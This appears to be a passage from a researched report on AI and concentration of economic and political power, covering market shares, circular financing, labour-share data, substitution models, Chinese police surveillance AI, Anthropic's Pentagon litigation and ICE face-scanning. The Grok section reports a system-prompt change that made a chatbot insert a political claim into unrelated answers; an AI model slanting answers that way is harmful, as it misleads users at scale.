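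Goldstein and Salib doubt that the market will tip toward one dominant company, because user data has become less important. Since late 2024, developers have made much of their progress through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A company therefore needs engineers who can build good training environments more than it needs the largest user base. This answers the argument about user data well, but engineers and training both cost money, so the richest companies keep an advantage.

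Rivals also can't follow the leader unless they can see roughly what it has achieved and are legally allowed to compete with it. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to keep their best systems for AI research to themselves. The lag between public models could then stay short while rivals fell further behind the secret ones. Strict limits on open-weight models would remove much of the competition that Goldstein and Salib rely on. Ng therefore has reason to worry about the rules that warnings might lead to, even if most companies have lobbied for less regulation.

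Goldstein and Salib would leave the market alone for now, partly because the hope of temporary profits encourages companies to invent things. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* similarly says that lasting market power and demonstrable harm to competition "remain elusive". Low prices suggest that customers aren't being overcharged yet, but they are weaker evidence about the future. Frontier developers were still losing money when Goldstein and Salib wrote, and a company that outlasts its rivals can raise prices later.

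### Investors that are also suppliers and customers

The HHI treats every company as independent, but many AI companies own parts of each other. Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024. In early 2026, *The Inference Bottleneck* also listed a Microsoft investment of up to $5 billion in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and in February 2026 it joined Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank in a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI.

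Shared investors might make rivals compete less aggressively. Treating OpenAI and Anthropic as a single company gives an upper limit on this effect. Their combined share of business use would be 57 per cent, and the HHI would rise by 2 × 32 × 25 = 1,600, from at least 2,049 to at least 3,649. The true effect is probably much smaller, because none of these investors controls either company and Altman's attacks on Anthropic suggest that shared investors aren't restraining him.

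Cloud companies can also gain influence through the terms of their investments. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff found that the developers had committed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, and had given those investors rights to a share of revenue or profits and some rights to be consulted. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change supplier, give cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor, and affect other developers' access to computing power. They did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

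The danger is greatest when the cloud company also sells its own models. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* points out that such a company could favour them over its customers' models. Marciniak's *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that customers may have many models to choose from that all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Akimitsu's low figure for model use doesn't measure this dependence.

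Integration can also increase competition. Goldstein and Salib note that Google designs its own AI chips, which makes it one of the few serious challengers to Nvidia. They also say that Microsoft and OpenAI clash as often as they collaborate.

When suppliers invest in their own customers, it is hard to tell how much real demand there is. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $8 billion in sales, and its shares may rise, although no outside customer has paid for anything. This is a simple form of circular financing. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer loop, in which company A invests in B, B in C, and C in A, to inflate market value. The paper also says that some loops are signs of a healthy, self-sustaining industry.

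Cen and colleagues built a public map of such ties from more than 13,000 documents, covering about 9,700 organisations. The map can show which organisations deal with each other, but public documents leave out private deals, so outsiders still can't calculate what share of the industry's revenue is money circulating among the same companies.

Debjani Ghosh, a distinguished fellow at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, warned in November 2026 that when the same companies fund, supply and buy from each other, it is hard to know whether growth reflects market demand, The Tribune reported. "This is not necessarily fraud," she wrote, but she didn't think it could support a resilient industry. She also complained that one company, which she didn't name, was becoming "the de facto bank of AI". The report of her post contains no figures, so it doesn't measure the problem she describes.

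The problem is probably worse for the sellers of chips and cloud services than for the developers. *The Inference Bottleneck* reports that about two-thirds of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, whose payments are not funded by Nvidia. Anthropic earns about 80 per cent of its revenue from businesses, and more than 500 customers pay it at least $1 million a year. Some of those customers may be start-ups living on investors' money, but most probably are not. Chip makers and cloud companies, by contrast, make some of their largest sales to developers they have funded.

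Circular financing can concentrate power even if all the demand is real. A company that supplies both money and scarce chips can help decide which developers survive. If one large developer failed, its suppliers could lose both their investment and a customer, and might then have less money for other developers.

### Who can stop whom

By market share, Nvidia's Jensen Huang is more powerful than Amodei, Altman or Musk, the men whose power Gates said will stun historians. A customer who dislikes Claude can switch to ChatGPT, Gemini or a free Chinese model, but a developer that loses access to Nvidia's chips has far fewer alternatives. Nvidia depends on TSMC, which depends on ASML. TSMC could halt Nvidia, and ASML could halt TSMC, but each would lose a customer it could not easily replace.

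Governments can interrupt this chain with less harm to themselves. China has done so with gallium, and the United States has limited exports of Nvidia's chips and, in June 2026, of an Anthropic model. States therefore hold much of the power at the concentrated stages. A warning from Amodei or Altman does little to change that, since neither controls those stages.

Developers have less power over prices, but they can have other kinds of power. Goldstein and Salib themselves describe a future in which AI companies have no monopoly and earn thin profit margins but are still "immensely powerful". Anthropic already had some of that power in April 2026, when it chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview to protect themselves.

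## Income and wealth: the data and the economic models

AI could make most people richer even if a few companies supplied all of it, so market shares alone don't show whether AI is concentrating wealth. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), addressed that question at Yale University on 12 November 2026. According to The Tribune, he said workers' share of US national income had fallen to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The richest tenth of households held nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth, and the poorest half held 2 per cent.

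Those figures are measurements, but Barr then described a possible future in which a few AI firms take most of the returns and the wealth of their owners and managers "will surge". He doesn't sell AI, so the charge of fear-mongering for profit hardly applies to him.

He also said that competition had so far kept access to AI "fairly broad", and that small businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models. That access helps customers but doesn't make them owners. A shopkeeper with a cheap chatbot subscription may work faster, but any profit on the subscription goes to the AI company's shareholders.

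### How much is older than ChatGPT

The labour share equals workers' hourly pay divided by the value of what they produce in an hour. It falls whenever productivity grows faster than pay, even if pay is rising. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics initially estimated the share at 52.9 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, according to GDN Online. That was down from 53.7 per cent in the first quarter and the lowest since the series began in 1947. For the share to fall that much, the value of hourly output must have grown about 1.5 per cent more than hourly pay (53.7 ÷ 52.9 ≈ 1.015).

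The decline began long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. According to Barr's account in Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market*, the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent for decades after the Second World War and started to fall in 2001. GDN Online attributes the long decline partly to weaker unions and globalisation, and Barr also names market concentration. Generative AI could have caused only the latest part of the decline. Barr said the fall sped up after the pandemic and was especially steep over the past year, and that measurement problems explain some of it but not all.

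Economists disagree about whether the recent fall in the labour share is unusual. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the share rose sharply when the pandemic began, declined modestly and then flattened out, much as it did around recessions before 2000. But econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, points out that low unemployment helped workers win a larger share in those earlier cycles, whereas this time the share has fallen despite low unemployment. The steep drop Barr described also doesn't match the flattening in the New York Fed's chart. Cho and Williams (2026), in *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus*, offer an explanation that doesn't require AI. In their model, the structural changes that move the economy's long-run interest rate also move the labour share.

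Wealth was already very concentrated before ChatGPT. Barr's figures come from the Federal Reserve's 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances and cover a single year, so they can't show a trend. The Congressional Budget Office used earlier rounds of that survey in *Trends in the Distribution of Family Wealth* (2022), which found that the richest tenth held 63 per cent of wealth in 1989 and 72 per cent in 2019, when the bottom half held only 2 per cent. The office adjusts the survey data, so a difference of a point or two from Barr's figures means little.

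In July, Barr (2026) put the richest tenth's share at 59 per cent in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*. He took that figure from a different Federal Reserve series than the one he used in his other speech, so the difference between the two doesn't show that the share rose by 15 points in four months.

The economist Paul Krugman writes in *The New Inequality* (2026) that higher pay for educated workers helped increase inequality from about 1980 to 2000, but that the main cause since then has been concentrated ownership of assets. If he is right, any income that AI moves from wages to profits will go largely to people who are already rich.

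### When more capital raises wages

Whether AI does move income to owners depends on how easily it can replace workers. Economists often study this with a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces with its capital K (machines, buildings and software) and its labour L. One common version is:

Y = [a × Kʳ + (1 − a) × Lʳ]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1) ÷ s

Y is output and a is the weight on capital. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily firms exchange workers for capital. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of using capital, firms raise their capital per worker by s per cent. In a competitive economy, firms pay for each input according to what one more unit of it would add to output, and capital's share of income is then:

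a × Kʳ ÷ [a × Kʳ + (1 − a) × Lʳ]

Suppose capital (K) grows from 1 to 4 while labour (L) stays at 1, and capital's weight in the production function (a) is 0.4. Capital's share of income starts at 40 per cent. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (s) is 2, then r, which equals (s − 1) ÷ s, is 0.5. K^r rises from 1 to 2, so capital's share rises to 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or 57 per cent. If s is 0.5, then r is −1 and K^r falls from 1 to 0.25, so capital's share falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or 14 per cent.

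| | Output | Capital's share | Total wages | Owners' income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before, K = 1 | 1.00 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| K = 4, s = 0.5 | 1.43 | 14% | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| K = 4, s = 1 (the limiting case) | 1.74 | 40% | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| K = 4, s = 2 | 1.96 | 57% | 0.84 | 1.12 |

When s is 0.5, owners' capital quadruples but their income from it halves. The new machines are of little use without people to work with them, so firms compete for workers and wages double. When s is 2, most of the gain goes to owners.

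But wages rise in every case, even when labour's share falls. Wages fall in this model only if AI takes over tasks that people used to do, which economists can represent as a larger weight on capital. If that weight, a, rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while K and L both stay at 1, output is still 1, but wages drop from 0.6 to 0.4.

Most estimates of s from past data are below 1, which favours workers. Robert Chirinko's 2008 review of the research put it between about 0.4 and 0.6. But those estimates describe machines that needed operators, and an AI agent may need very few. If s were above 1, we would expect labour's share of income to fall during a boom in data centres, but weaker unions could cause the same fall whatever the value of s. Studies of how people use AI at work are more informative, though none gives a number for s.

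### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), one of the most detailed of these studies, uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It follows a fixed set of firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could take over. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment after November 2022 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three.

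Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 by the same measure. It opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these workers lost their jobs.

The same records count against claims of mass unemployment. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent over the period, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The records show no comparable gap for older workers in exposed jobs. Barr said in July that there was little evidence of displacement across the economy, citing a survey of corporate executives and a study of job postings.

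Attributing the measured gap to AI is an interpretation. Critics objected as soon as Brynjolfsson's team published its first version in August 2025, and economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). That explanation has become less convincing because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The gap also persists when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

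Others point to remote work, because many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home and a firm might hire fewer beginners if it finds them hard to train remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with data on remote work by occupation, some of it from the economists Lambert and Schindler, and found that the gap remained. Remote work also doesn't explain well why the losses are largest where people use AI to automate tasks.

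Education is a harder problem because the gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education that different occupations require. The data can't show whether something else is hurting young graduates or AI is hurting them because it is good at what they learned at college. Exposed occupations also began to diverge from others around the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The researchers say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the study, that they can't yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause.

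According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, other studies have found that similar effects on young people's hiring began in 2022 in the United States and Britain. ChatGPT was available only for the last month of that year, so something other than AI probably started the decline, even if AI later made it worse. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that several prominent studies correlate employment with an occupation's exposure to AI. Such correlations don't show whether a firm chose to use AI instead of hiring someone.

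The evidence most relevant to s comes from how people use AI. Brynjolfsson's team used Anthropic data that classify requests to Claude by whether they automate a task or help a person do it. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly helped people, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. AI therefore seems to substitute for labour in some occupations and complement it in others, so a single value of s could be misleading.

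The gap can't explain much of the fall in the labour share. Workers aged 22 to 25 earn only a small part of all wages, and the study found no matching change in base pay.

### Larger gains for weaker workers

Experiments give more hope that AI could narrow pay gaps. In one that Barr described in July, college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first unaided and then with AI. AI cut the average time by 40 per cent, which means about two-thirds more output per hour (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67), and raised quality by 18 per cent. The people who had done worst without AI improved most.

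Inexperienced workers can gain most from AI in the experiments and still lose ground in hiring, as the payroll data show. If AI lets one junior analyst do the work of two, the firm may need only one. The experiment would not capture this, because it had a fixed list of assignments and no employer deciding whom to hire. The outcome can be better for workers, as in Barr's example of spreadsheets, which replaced the simpler parts of accounting but made accountants more productive.

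The "weaker" workers in this experiment were still graduates, and people with less education use AI less. In a Federal Reserve survey, 43 per cent of workers with a graduate degree said they had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 per cent of those with a high-school education or less. If AI mostly helps the people who use it, the difference in use could widen the pay gap between graduates and everyone else, even while AI narrows the gaps among graduates.

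Barr also hopes that AI will create jobs nobody has imagined, as earlier technologies did. His example is weak. He says that by some estimates 12 million Americans make a full-time living as social media influencers, but that would be about one in fourteen workers, and his source is a LinkedIn post.

### Why owners might gain at workers' expense

Economists worried about machines and wages long before AI companies existed that could profit from the worry. David Ricardo told the British Parliament in 1819 that machinery would not hurt workers, but wrote in 1821 that it was often "very injurious" to them. Krugman (2026) recounts this in *Technology, Capital and Skills* and adds that economists still debate whether Ricardo was right about the Industrial Revolution.

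Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz gave a modern version of Ricardo's argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). They describe two ways AI could increase inequality. Innovators may earn far more than their inventions cost, especially if patents or a lack of rivals let them charge high prices. AI may also change the demand for labour and so lower the wages of people who neither buy nor sell AI.

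Suppose AI raises output from 100 to 110 while wages fall from 60 to 50. Owners' income then rises from 40 to 60. Taxing owners 10 and giving it to workers would return workers' income to 60 and leave owners with 50, still 10 more than before. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that AI can benefit everyone if governments can redistribute at low cost. That condition is demanding because owners could use their new wealth to resist the tax.

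Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson put more weight on the choice of technology. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that higher productivity raises wages only if a technology makes additional workers more useful, usually by creating new tasks for them, and if workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. A factory that replaces nearly all its workers with robots has very high output per worker but no reason to hire more people. They argue that most British workers saw little improvement in the first decades of industrialisation because both conditions were missing.

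They treat s as partly a choice. Developers could build AI that helps nurses and electricians do more, or AI that does office work without people, and a government could use taxes and research money to encourage the first kind. But it is hard to know in advance which kind a product will turn out to be. An official might reasonably have mistaken the first spreadsheet for a threat to accountants.

Krugman's main argument in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (October 2026) is that spending on data centres is crowding out investment in housing, manufacturing and almost everything else. Data centres use enormous amounts of capital and employ very few people, so demand for labour falls when investment moves to them. He expects slower wage growth and perhaps falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. The argument doesn't depend on AI replacing anyone, and the effect could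 occur even if AI turned out to be disappointing. The effect would weaken if the boom ended and the money returned to housing and factories, so the argument supports a prediction about the next few years better than one about the next century.

### If machines could do every job

The most extreme forecast comes from *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *Capital in the 22nd Century* revisits the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it.

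Differences in saving alone can widen the wealth gap. Suppose two families each earn 10 per cent a year on their investments, and the richer one reinvests all of its return while the other spends half. After 50 years, the ratio between their fortunes has grown about tenfold ((1.10 ÷ 1.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 10).

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. In a post that OKX reprinted, Patel argued that as the rich accumulated capital, workers became the scarce input, so returns on capital fell and wages rose. In the formula, this means s was below 1. AI and robots that could fully replace people would end this correction, because the rich could keep accumulating capital without making labour scarcer.

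Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, an interview with Trammell, adds that inheritance would matter far more because nobody could work their way to a fortune. Poor countries might also stop catching up with rich ones, since cheap labour would no longer attract investment. Trammell also thinks wealth is already becoming more concentrated because companies that stay private while they grow reserve much of the gain for founders, employees and selected investors.

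Trammell and Patel's forecast is conditional. They do not say when artificial general intelligence will arrive, so the current labour share can neither confirm nor refute the forecast. Their critics have mostly disputed the conditions on which it depends.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht objects that Trammell and Patel jump to an economy in which labour earns almost nothing. He distinguishes a fall in the labour share from 60 to 30 per cent from a fall to practically zero. The second requires either that people have no comparative advantage in any task or that capital grows without limit. With the numbers used above and s at 2, capital per worker would have to grow about 12-fold to bring labour's share down to 30 per cent, and about 22,000-fold to bring it to 1 per cent. The larger increase would take about 340 years at 3 per cent growth a year, or about 55 years at 20 per cent,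 which Trammell and Patel's readers might expect from self-replicating robots. Albrecht is right that zero is an extreme case, but a fall to 30 per cent would already be a drastic change.

Another reply is that people may always want some things from other people, such as live music, childcare or a sympathetic doctor. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* says people who make content could benefit greatly, but admits this may be wishful thinking. If everyone kept spending a fifth of their income on other people's work, labour's share of income couldn't fall below 20 per cent, however good the machines became.

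Trammell takes up his commentators' objection in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, published by Forethought. He notes that in every standard model of automation and growth, labour's share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. If machines can do everything people can and outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect more income than workers, just as non-Italians together earn more than Italians. But the models' agreement isn't independent evidence if they all leave out a preference for human work. Whether labour's share would fall that far depends on what very rich people will want to buy in an economy where machines can do everything, which nobody has been able to observe.

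Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Piketty was wrong about the past, but argues that Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes too much stability, rather than being too gloomy. The forecast requires human owners to keep their wealth and pass it safely to heirs. It also implicitly requires the world to go on supporting human life after machines have replaced all human labour. If people lost control of those machines, the distribution of shares among human families would matter very little.

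### Fortunes made from AI

Some people have already become very rich from AI. A 1 per cent stake in Anthropic would have risen in value from $3.8 billion in February 2026 to $9.65 billion in June, or somewhat less after the company issued new shares. The company was private throughout, so most Americans could not buy its shares directly.

According to Asianet Newsable, Barr said that the richest 1 per cent of US households held nearly $60 trillion, about a third of the total. Total household wealth would therefore be about $180 trillion, and the bottom half's 2 per cent share about $3.6 trillion. In June Anthropic was worth more than a quarter of the bottom half's wealth.

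But Anthropic was worth only about 0.5 per cent of all household wealth. Even if its entire gain in value between February and June had gone to the richest tenth, their share of national wealth would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. Nvidia and the large cloud companies are worth far more, so they could have a larger effect, though ordinary savers own part of them through pension funds. It is also hard to tell how much of a cloud company's value comes from AI rather than its older businesses.

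These gains can disappear quickly. AI shares were in turmoil on the day Barr spoke at Yale, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. A crash could wipe out most of a founder's wealth if nearly all of it is in one company's shares, but workers whose jobs disappeared during the boom might not get them back.

Amodei has said that extreme wealth came before most of AI's economic effects. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he noted that John D. Rockefeller's fortune, at its height, equalled about 2 per cent of US output. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Most of Musk's fortune came from Tesla and SpaceX, which first became known for cars and rockets, though investors now value both partly for their work on AI.

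In the same essay, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If they do, they will be much less rich than their shares suggest, but they will still choose which causes receive the money.

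## Cases in which AI has been used to gain or hold political power

The best measurements of AI helping a government to hold power come from China, and most predate ChatGPT. Court papers document the American cases of 2025 and 2026 in more detail, but nobody has measured their effects. In each case, official records or data establish some of the facts, but others are one party's allegations or points on which courts disagree.

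### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether Chinese police buy facial-recognition AI after local unrest, and whether the AI then reduces unrest. The researchers combined news data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts, including 28,023 between facial-recognition firms and police or other security agencies. One police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

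Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest.

Something else, such as rapid growth, could cause both unrest and purchases, so the researchers also used the weather. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest, but it gives police no direct reason to buy software. The researchers started with 18 weather measures and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest, mostly on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted this way raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

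The effect of AI on later unrest is harder to measure. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead checked whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where police already had more AI:

unrest = b₁ × AI + b₂ × weather + b₃ × weather × AI + other factors

They estimated b₂ at 0.92 and b₃ at −0.23, with everything measured in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, one standard deviation more of unrest-prone weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI, the same change in weather raised unrest by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, about a quarter less.

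| What local agencies had already bought (one standard deviation more) | Reduction in the weather's effect | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police facial-recognition AI | 25% | 0% to 49% |
| Police AI together with high-resolution cameras | 62% | 13% to over 100% |
| AI for hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies | 5% | −2% to 11% |

The confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, are wide, and the one for police AI alone barely excludes zero. But the pattern makes sense if the AI works. AI that hospitals and schools bought made little difference, and cameras without AI did not effectively suppress unrest. AI seems to have let police pick out and follow individuals in more footage than officers could watch.

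Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. A government that needs fewer officers on the street depends less on people who might refuse an order.

Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Censorship could have distorted the news reports of unrest, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. The purchases are well documented, and they probably affected unrest, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Chinese courts, newspapers and voters had little power to stop the purchases or their effect on unrest.

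### Selling surveillance abroad

Police contracts also helped the firms that won them. Within two years of a first contract issued after unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, many of them for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Even so, Beraja and colleagues found only 176 export deals among 7,837 firms.

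In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. These countries showed no similar preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technologies. The imports also coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions.

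The sales are documented, but their political effect is uncertain. A government may buy surveillance AI because it is already becoming more repressive, so the decline might have happened anyway. Companies outside China also sell this kind of technology. The trade data in *AI-tocracy* include a German company's security equipment for a bridge in China and an Israeli company's tools for Brazil's federal police.

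### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, the government and the AI company Anthropic have fought over who decides how the military may use AI. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a person's decision.

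In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. An agency that already holds huge amounts of data on Americans can use AI to search and connect far more of it than human analysts could read. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

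The government argued that a private company should not decide how the military operates. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that this authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. The Pentagon also said it didn't intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The claim that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance with Claude is therefore only an allegation, although its demand to be free of the restriction is documented.

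On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive the label (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

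The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts:

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law at issue | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | Refused to suspend the label, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September |
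| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude's restrictions made it unreliable |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, but later conceded that the company had no such access. The Pentagon had also continued to negotiate a contract after announcing the ban, which Lin thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

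The majority in Washington said Anthropic's motive didn't matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which concerned a different law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

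The judges were partly considering different risks. Anthropic can't alter a model that the Pentagon is already running, but it decides how to train the next one. A commander has good reason to worry about a model that might refuse an order during an operation. But Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement procedures, as the legal blog Notice & Comment points out. That would have protected the military without labeling the company a security risk.

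On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work,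 but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using it.

Anthropic's dispute with the US government is evidence against Joel Kotkin's claim, in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), that the leading technology companies are "far more powerful" than Trump or any state except China. His main evidence is that some of them are worth more than whole countries. But Anthropic was worth hundreds of billions of dollars when a president cut it off from the federal government with a social media post, and it has needed the courts to win back part of what it lost.

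Yet a private company was also setting limits for an elected government, and voters can't remove Amodei. This kind of control is partly new, because an AI developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, while a gun maker can't build its views about legitimate targets into a rifle. The power is limited as long as the military has other suppliers, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many who had never raised such concerns. If only one company could supply a capability the military needed, its refusal would amount to a veto. For domestic surveillance, a company's refusal might still protect people until Congress updates the law, but the protection would depend on the principles of the company's leaders and on whether its rivals also refused.

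The refusal is also relevant to Anthropic's sincerity. The contract was small compared with the company's revenue, but Anthropic told the court that the label could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. Amodei knew about the threat when he refused. Refusing was a risky way to attract customers, though he might have expected to gain some who admired his stand. Lin found that the government punished the company partly for its public criticism. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers might have gained from its exclusion.

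### Musk and Grok's political answers

Some company owners can influence politics more directly, by changing what a chatbot tells its users. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Musk, who was born there, had often made similar claims. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy. xAI did not name the person responsible, so Musk's involvement is only an allegation.

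Musk's influence over Grok is better documented for July 2025. When a user asked Grok about the greatest threat to Western civilisation, its answer was misinformation and polarisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of Musk's main concerns. The New York Times, which reported the exchange, also put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, its answers to more than half had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, so Musk's control was imprecise.

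A newspaper owner can also impose his politics, but he needs editors and reporters to do it, and they can resign or leak his instructions. Someone with access to a system prompt can change a chatbot's answers to millions of people with a few sentences. Users noticed the South Africa answers within hours, and xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts and promising round-the-clock monitoring. Those checks would work less well against a gradual change in training, which wouldn't appear in a published prompt. There is no good evidence that any of these changes affected an election.

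### Face scans by US immigration agents

American immigration agents use AI similar to the kind Beraja and colleagues studied. Mobile Fortify, an app listed in the Department of Homeland Security's official inventory of AI systems, compares a photograph of someone's face with government records. WIRED reported in January 2026 that, according to the inventory, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had been using the app since May 2025 but had not completed an assessment of its impact. Under federal guidance, agencies are supposed to complete that assessment before they deploy such a system.

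In a lawsuit that month, Illinois and Chicago alleged that agents had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. In an Oregon case, a border official testified that the app had returned two different names for the same woman.

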